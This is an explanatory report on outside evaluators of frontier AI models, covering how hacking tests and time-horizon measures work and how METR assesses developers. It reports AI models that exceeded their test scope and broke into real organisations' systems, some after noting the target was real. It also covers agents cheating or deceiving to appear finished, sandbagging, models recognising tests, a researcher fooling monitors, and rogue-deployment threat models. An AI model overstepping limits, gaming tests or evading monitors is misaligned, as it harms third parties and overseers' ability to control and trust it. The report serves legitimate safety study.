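# Third-party evaluators in frontier AI safety testing: roles, independence and accountability for incidents

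## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and in what roles?

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models, review its safety claims or investigate its incidents. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. Much of the testing, which sometimes includes telling the model to hack into a computer, takes place before release, when the developer does not yet know what the model can do.

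In 2026 some of that hacking affected real organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models, set to work on practice targets, had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet through a faulty evaluation environment (the machines, network, tools and instructions a model works with during a test) supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. By 7 August two of its competitors, OpenAI and Meta, had each acknowledged an incident involving Irregular too, as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026).

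Some incidents that summer happened in tests run by organizations other than Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had strayed outside a test it was running. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did so during an internal OpenAI evaluation.

### What a hacking test consists of

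All these exercises were dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. In one that Irregular built, the model helps a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model has to survey the company's assets, find and use private keys, learn its way around the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection. A model that manages this in a simulation could probably do it for a real employee, and the developer wants to know that before release.

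Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target system. The format comes from human hacking contests. The largest for school and college students is Carnegie Mellon's PicoCTF, where entrants take malware apart, break into systems and decrypt files. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Keane Lucas, whom Anthropic employs to attack its own systems, entered Claude in PicoCTF on a whim in spring 2025 and began by pasting the first challenge into the ordinary chat window. When developers use the format for testing, they give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that the flag is on another machine on the network, and let it choose how to get there. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluations, in February 2025, used Cybench, a public set of 40 such challenges.

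A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. The range that the UK AI Security Institute used in July 2026 had three connected environments, and the models had to compromise all three to reach a final flag. An exercise can therefore be both a cyber range and a capture-the-flag challenge, but OpenAI (2026) uses the terms separately for the two outside tests that went wrong with its models, calling Irregular's "Capture-the-Flag-style" and the Institute's a cyber range. Internet access was the more important difference in practice. Irregular intended its environment to be sealed off, whereas the Institute deliberately provided a live connection so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. The Institute's instructions also set the scope of the test by listing the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they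 could not.

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Its transcript records the model's actions, their results and usually its written reasoning. In July 2026, Anthropic went through 141,006 runs to find the six that made up its first three incidents.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, is often the best evidence of what it took its situation to be. In four of those six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at some point that the system it was attacking was real, and continued the attack. But a chain of thought may leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour, and some models write it with a reader in mind. When Apollo Research, another evaluator, asked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon during testing whether it was being evaluated, the model's reasoning included the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", as Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*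 reports.

Released models come with cyber safeguards, which are filters and monitors that block hacking. One example is a classifier, a program that screens messages between user and model and stops those that look like attacks. Evaluators often have these safeguards switched off, because a blocked attempt reveals little about what the model could have done. The Claude models in Irregular's environment ran without them but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic believes its ordinary safeguards would have stopped the break-ins. For some tests, developers also remove the safety training and supply a "helpful-only" version, which will answer anything. When the safeguards are off, preventing attacks on real targets depends heavily on the test environment.

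### Who the evaluators are

Irregular is an Israeli company that sells security testing to AI developers. It simulates attacks by models and attacks on them. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company (SecurityWeek, *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*), which started in 2023 as Pattern Labs (SiliconANGLE, *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models*, 2025). It was called Irregular by 17 September 2025, when it announced $80 million of investment (Irregular, 2025). OpenAI cited its results in the system cards (the documents on testing and safety that accompany a new model) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also lists work with Anthropic and the UK government.

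METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It studies AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, mainly to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's own archive, the team's planned departure was announced on 19 September 2023, and the new name dates from 4 December that year.

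The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute around the first international AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its remit covers hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. It evaluated 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the Institute never endorses a model as safe. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked with OpenAI on the security of OpenAI's agents.

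Since 2023, Apollo Research has worked on what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It started under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and said it would sell monitoring tools for AI agents while continuing its research (Apollo Research, 2026).

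Two other organizations, Redwood Research and SecureBio, come up less often. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that does applied work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It had a project under way in August 2021, according to its EA Forum entry. SecureBio works on biological risk. OpenAI has used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, among other outside measures, alongside its own.

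### Four kinds of work

The word "evaluation" gets attached to four different jobs, and an outsider needs different access for each and has different things to answer for.

An outside evaluator can build a test for someone else to run, in which case it is responsible for the test's quality but does not need access to the model. Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform in this way for a study of AI cyberattack capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute provides free software for running evaluations, called Inspect, which other governments and some leading developers use. Apollo Research developed deception evaluations for the institute under contract.

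Evaluators take on more work when they run the tests themselves. The developer gives them access to a model, often an unreleased version, and they apply their own methods and report what they find. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo has done it for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, looking mainly for deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release.

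Irregular both supplies test environments and runs tests, and the two roles sometimes overlap. Anthropic describes its partners as organisations that "create and assist in running" some of its evaluations. In the Claude incidents, Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic supplied a prompt telling the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic found the break-ins in its transcripts and notified Irregular on 27 July. In OpenAI's case, Irregular was running the tests itself, and it notified OpenAI two days later. Who can notice a problem depends a good deal on who holds the transcripts.

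Reviewing a developer's safety argument differs from testing a model because the reviewer is judging reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim and may rest on documents and interviews as well as tests. METR is the main reviewer. Since October 2025 it has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues how much danger its models pose and why. METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

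Sometimes the only practical role for outside evaluators is to review the developer's own tests. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. Testing this required large-scale retraining, which few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment or skill to do. OpenAI therefore did the work itself and asked METR and others to criticise the method. It changed parts of the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

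Reviewers can also check a developer's defences by attacking them. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. *About Apollo* describes a longer pilot in which six Apollo Research staff work inside OpenAI for four months as embedded evaluators, with two public reports to follow.

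The remaining role is investigating incidents after they happen. The investigator has to reconstruct events from transcripts and, when possible, from further experiments on the same models. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the models behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic also approached METR about reviewing the Claude incidents, with access to all the transcripts and the relevant models. While assembling transcripts for the review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included the fourth incident.

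Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute have both investigated what went wrong in their own environments. Those inquiries are useful, but an organisation examining its own environment is not an outside investigator, even if it is a third party in the rest of its work. Outside incident investigation is also a new role. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) lists independent evaluations, methodology reviews and trials by subject experts as types of outside collaboration, but not incident investigation.

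### Why developers use outsiders

Developers have large testing teams of their own, but they also use outside evaluators, partly to get a wider variety of tests. Anthropic says its partners bring more diverse environments and scenarios than it could build alone, and a model that does badly on a developer's own exercises may do well on someone else's.

Outside testers also contribute expertise, most clearly in biology. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try out dangerous projects they had devised themselves on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave real step-by-step help and where it only summarised. These judgements would have been hard to capture with a fixed list of questions.

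Outside testing can also add credibility. OpenAI writes that it wants protection against "self-confirmation", which is a reasonable worry because a team that has built a model and hopes to release it is badly placed to be the only judge of its safety. An outside evaluator helps with this only if it is willing to disappoint the developer, as Apollo has sometimes been. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had been given only three days, and in 41–51% of samples the model had remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

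## How is an outside test of hacking ability designed and run?

Irregular typically completes a hacking evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, so Apollo's three days were not unusually short. A round of pre-release tests involves at least thousands of simulations, which Irregular runs on the model the developer plans to release, a baseline model for comparison, and often other models. It can work this fast because the scenarios, networks and scoring rules already exist when the model arrives.

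Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but it has published a good deal about how it makes them. One scenario, in which a malicious employee wants a model's help to reach a production database, involves most of the choices a designer has to make.

### Choosing a threat and writing the scenario

According to Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, designers start by identifying the decision the results will inform. They then describe how harm could occur, identify the capabilities an attacker would need, and set thresholds for those capabilities.

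In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide how heavily to guard GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the company's top level of cyber capability. One is to develop working exploits, without human help, for zero-days (flaws that nobody has yet reported) in many well-defended critical systems. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

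The choice of a malicious employee followed similar reasoning, as Irregular's analysts and its clients had both identified such a person as an important real-world risk. The employee already works inside the company and may lack only the skill to go further, which a capable model could supply.

Irregular bases its scenarios on real attacks. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes how staff extract the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced, then arrange them as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to the goal showing what the attacker needs before each step. If the goal is a database, one route might run through a private key on a shared drive, and another through a colleague who can be persuaded to give up a password. The staff then build a new network to fit the tree.

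Evaluators used to rely on single tasks, such as exploiting one flaw in one program, but models have become too good at them. On Cybench, the public set that Anthropic began with, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a rise from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn on hard tasks that Irregular had never published. Some models that could do each step of an attack still failed when they had to combine them. No model had solved any of Irregular's scenario suite when Irregular announced it in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*.

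The authors of a scenario also rate its difficulty before any model attempts it. Under the system in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, they split the scenario into steps and rate each step, usually from 0 to 10, on five capabilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering information, deceiving people and staying hidden. The scale refers to human skill. A newcomer to security research could manage anything below 4, while a 9 calls for the best people in the field. The ratings for a step, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, combine as follows:

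$$\text{step score} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

Because the formula uses exponentials, the hardest part of a step largely determines its score. If writing the exploit rates 3.0 and staying hidden rates 1.9, the step scores 3.2; two ratings of 3.0 give 3.7. The same formula combines the steps, and the method then adds as many as two points for planning and coordinating the whole operation. In Irregular's worked example, which imitates the Russian espionage group APT29, the hardest of ten steps scores 3.4, which is within a newcomer's ability, but the whole operation scores 5.4 and would need an experienced researcher.

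### Building the network

The malicious employee scenario needs a convincing company. Irregular's simulated companies have websites, login pages, internal wikis, outdated machines and configuration mistakes. Simulated colleagues answer messages, some more warily than others, and in certain scenarios the model has to find a password in a recorded meeting. Irregular's engineers normally check that no real company or website already uses the simulated company's name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released a tool, Inspect Cyber, that makes some of the routine setup easier.

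Realistic detail makes the result a better guide to what the model could do in a real company, but it also makes it harder for the model to notice that it has left the test. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so a target can look real without being outside the exercise. Designers could instead use obviously fake companies with web addresses that cannot exist on the public internet. An attack on a real business would then be hard to explain as a mistake. But the model would also recognize that it was being tested, and might behave differently than it would when working for a real employee.

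The targets in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* are real products, including phones, routers, databases and browsers. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the starting position, and leaves the method to the model. The difficulty changes as vendors patch some flaws and researchers publish others, so Irregular compares models only on the same dated snapshot of the benchmark, and only when it tests them at the same time.

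### Internet access or isolation

Irregular argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a less realistic test is less useful for predicting misuse.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run in which the model had to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off space for running code. The model looked through the sandbox software's code repository and noticed a bug fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, built an exploit and found the flag about five hours after the fix was merged. The next official release, which contained the fix, came out four days later. A real attacker could have used the same gap between fix and release, and a test with no view of the live repository would have missed it.

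The main argument for isolating the test environment is that a model can't attack outsiders it can't reach. Isolation also makes results easier to interpret, since a model with a browser may find a published solution, and the websites it finds will differ between runs. OpenAI kept the environment offline when it ran ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 exploit-writing challenges, partly to prevent cheating and partly to leave fewer ways out of the sandbox.

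The case for isolation seems stronger in the malicious employee scenario. The database is on an internal network, and the designers can put the usual hacking tools there too. That would meet much of the need UK AISI gave for internet access in its July range, though not the need to read about new flaws. An isolated test can still be difficult and informative. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases without public internet access. But somebody has to check that the network is sealed, because a misconfiguration can leave it open, as one did in Irregular's environment.

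Evaluators also have to look in several places for advice on matters such as sandbox configuration. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, mentions this as an extra difficulty in testing agents and refers readers to guides by METR, the US standards body NIST and others.

### Instructions and safeguards

In the employee scenario, the instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. Anthropic's prompt for its Claude tests also called the environment a simulation and set no limits on where to look for the flag.

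Leaving the scope open makes the test harder, because finding the right machine is part of an attacker's skill. But it also leaves a model that gets stuck with no instruction against trying other systems. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

A stated scope can still omit something important. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's instructions did not explain how the models could use the live internet. Some models also exceed the limits they are given. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

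When evaluators switch off the cyber safeguards, which Anthropic calls standard practice, they are testing a version of the model that the public will not get. Irregular warned that its GPT-5.6 Sol results were not a direct assessment of how people could misuse the released version.

Even with the filters off, a model's safety training may lead it to refuse, and a refusal counts as a failure. In OpenAI's biology tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but it would have scored 90% if OpenAI had counted every refusal as correct. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this problem, but that version is also the least likely to hold back if it reaches a real system.

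### Running and scoring

To operate a computer, a model needs a harness, also called a scaffold. This software passes the model's commands to the machines and returns the results. Irregular gives the model a goal, details of the environment, instructions for its tools and a limited number of interactions. Long scenarios can take hundreds of turns.

Scoring is mostly automatic. The flag is a random string that nobody could guess, and a run counts as a success if the string appears in a command, in the command's output or in the model's reply. This avoids disputes about whether the model broke in, but a model can sometimes succeed without showing the intended skill. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the known browser flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw and used it to take control of the program. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to confirm that the model exploited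 the intended flaw.

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how far a model got. If the malicious employee's assistant found the keys and logged into the database server but never extracted the data, it would score zero, the same as a model that did nothing. Irregular's FrontierCyber therefore includes markers of partial progress. On a phone, for instance, the staff install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably found a way to get information from outside the browser. Experts read the transcripts, with help from an AI scoring agent, and credit partial progress separately.

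### Reporting the results

After the tests, the developer summarises them in its system card. OpenAI gave Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra four paragraphs, and Irregular published a longer account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Irregular had reported on earlier in the year, so there are two sets of figures for that model. Irregular calls its single tasks "atomic" challenges.

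| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier report | GPT-5.6 Sol, as baseline | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic challenges solved at least once | 22 of 22 | not published | 20 of 22 |
| Atomic average, finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
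| Atomic average, evading detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |

The two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol show why a baseline is necessary. Its FrontierCyber score rose from 10% to 15% between the reports, although the model's name had not changed. Irregular had added challenges in the meantime, and other conditions may have differed too. On the same snapshot, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but comparing it with the earlier figure would make the increase look roughly fourfold.

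Irregular's difficulty ratings did not reliably predict which FrontierCyber challenges two models would find difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did much better on Easy challenges (63%), but solved more of the Hard ones (39%) than of the Medium ones (30%). Irregular knows its predictions can be wrong, and advises reading results across the whole suite.

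The average success rate and the number of scenarios solved at least once also measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% across ten scenarios but never solved four of them. If each scenario counts equally, its average on the other six was about 45%. The number solved matters more when a malicious employee can retry safely, because the attack only has to work once, while the average matters more when the first failed attempt will alert the security team.

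### What repeated runs can establish

A model's results vary from run to run, so a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours.

The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%. To see how uncertain that is, one can use the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. With *p* the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

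$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For three successes in ten, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or roughly 11% to 60%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the model would succeed more often than it fails.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result, 31% to 83%, overlaps considerably with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would still split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence, because the earlier version could not complete it and the later one did so in three of ten attempts.

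Failures are easier to misread. Suppose a model can get the malicious employee into the database in 5% of runs. An evaluator who runs the test ten times would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of recording no successes, even though the model can do the job. An attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 5% of the time. Irregular runs thousands of simulations, but it divides them among several models and many scenarios and settings, so there may be few runs of any one combination.

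More runs on the same network don't show how a model would perform on other networks. UK AISI's two ranges had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A high score on these ranges shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company once it is inside the network. UK AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

### How effort changes the result

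All these calculations take the test conditions as fixed, but a model that fails may succeed with more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), a better harness or a longer run. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. It accepts that this understates what they can do, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to measure the trend. GPT-5.5 solved five of the Institute's six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the Institute removed the limit. On the ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving when it used up its budget of 100 million tokens.

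The harness can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular tries several harnesses on FrontierCyber and, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported the result from the best one. Reporting the best result makes sense when the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could achieve, but it makes the results harder to compare with those of evaluators who use a single simple harness.

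Where a model fails also affects what evaluators can conclude. The early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, so UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks.

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. But OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system, giving it web access and up to 64 subagents but no hints. After 29 hours, it had a working exploit for a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It broke into the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

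Irregular may have tested different systems, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the browser attack alone took 41 hours, most of the time Irregular usually takes to complete a whole evaluation. It would have been a mistake to read Irregular's result as proof that GPT-6 Astra could not break into hardened systems.

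## How does METR assess a model or a whole company?

Irregular and UK AISI mostly test whether a model can carry out particular attacks. METR is more interested in how much technical work a model could do without supervision, so it needs a scale that covers both a ten-minute bug fix and a week of research. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

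### How the time horizon works

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person.

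The model then attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the time a skilled human needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the slope of the curve, the chance of success is:

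$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, and the success rate falls to 23%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be about 48 minutes for this model.

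A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who already knows the code. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals and answers that a program can check. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it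 judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with around seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the newer rate, rather than a little more than threefold.

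When horizons grow this fast, models soon succeed at most of the available tasks. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs plenty of tasks that are shorter than it and plenty that are longer. If a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and METR has nothing longer to give it, the horizon could be about 40 hours with a slope of 0.6 or about 23 hours with a slope of 0.9. Results on the shorter tasks may not be enough to determine which slope is right.

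Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation in early 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

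New long tasks are slow to produce because a person should first complete each one to show how long it takes. A 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and if the person fails, METR has no completion time to use. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. It estimated the others, and any error in those estimates carries over into the horizon.

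Successful runs need checking too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes apparent successes on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

Many long tasks have no answer that a program can check, so METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, however, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested. A 27-hour horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can build a large program to a clear specification, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a research project.

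### From testing models to assessing companies

A time horizon also doesn't measure what a company lets its model do, how closely anyone watches it, or how the model behaves when it gets stuck. Tests tied to a public release are also limited because developers use their best models internally first and never release some of them. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whole companies in an exercise it designed to repeat at regular intervals.

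Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report.

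METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' capabilities using benchmarks, company information and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

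To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no agent that, outside an artificial scenario, had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its evidence on motive came largely from agents doing ordinary work or taking capability tests.

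Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. METR concluded from details of the models' architecture that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work. The monitors varied in quality. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model that has to reason in writing can't keep its notes private in the same way.

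METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going once the company made a serious effort to shut it down. This conclusion covered four companies in early 2026 and depended on the agents' poor stealth and need to reason in writing, weaknesses that better models might lose. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

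### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question and gathered much of the evidence itself. When METR reviews a developer's risk report, the developer has already chosen the question and gathered the evidence, and METR judges whether the conclusion follows from that evidence.

The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Its case against all nine drew on three claims about Opus 4:

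- It was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

METR graded each claim on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agreed. It had the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, interviews with key employees and answers to a questionnaire. It could also use the time horizons it had already measured for the two models.

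METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had the most trouble with the claim about hidden reasoning, because a model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple bad goal. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, as METR called it, without Anthropic's tests making it obvious, but considered that unlikely.

They also disagreed about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic thought a scheming model would gain little from it, since a model that seems unreliable gets used less and so has fewer chances for sabotage. METR replied that a model might still want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities, or wait for a better opportunity. Neither objection changed the verdict, but the process did improve the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant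 issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

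METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence against frequent and obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against misbehaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances. No developer has such evidence before a release.

Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, the section of its February risk report on AI automating research. This time METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and one weak point was a staff survey.

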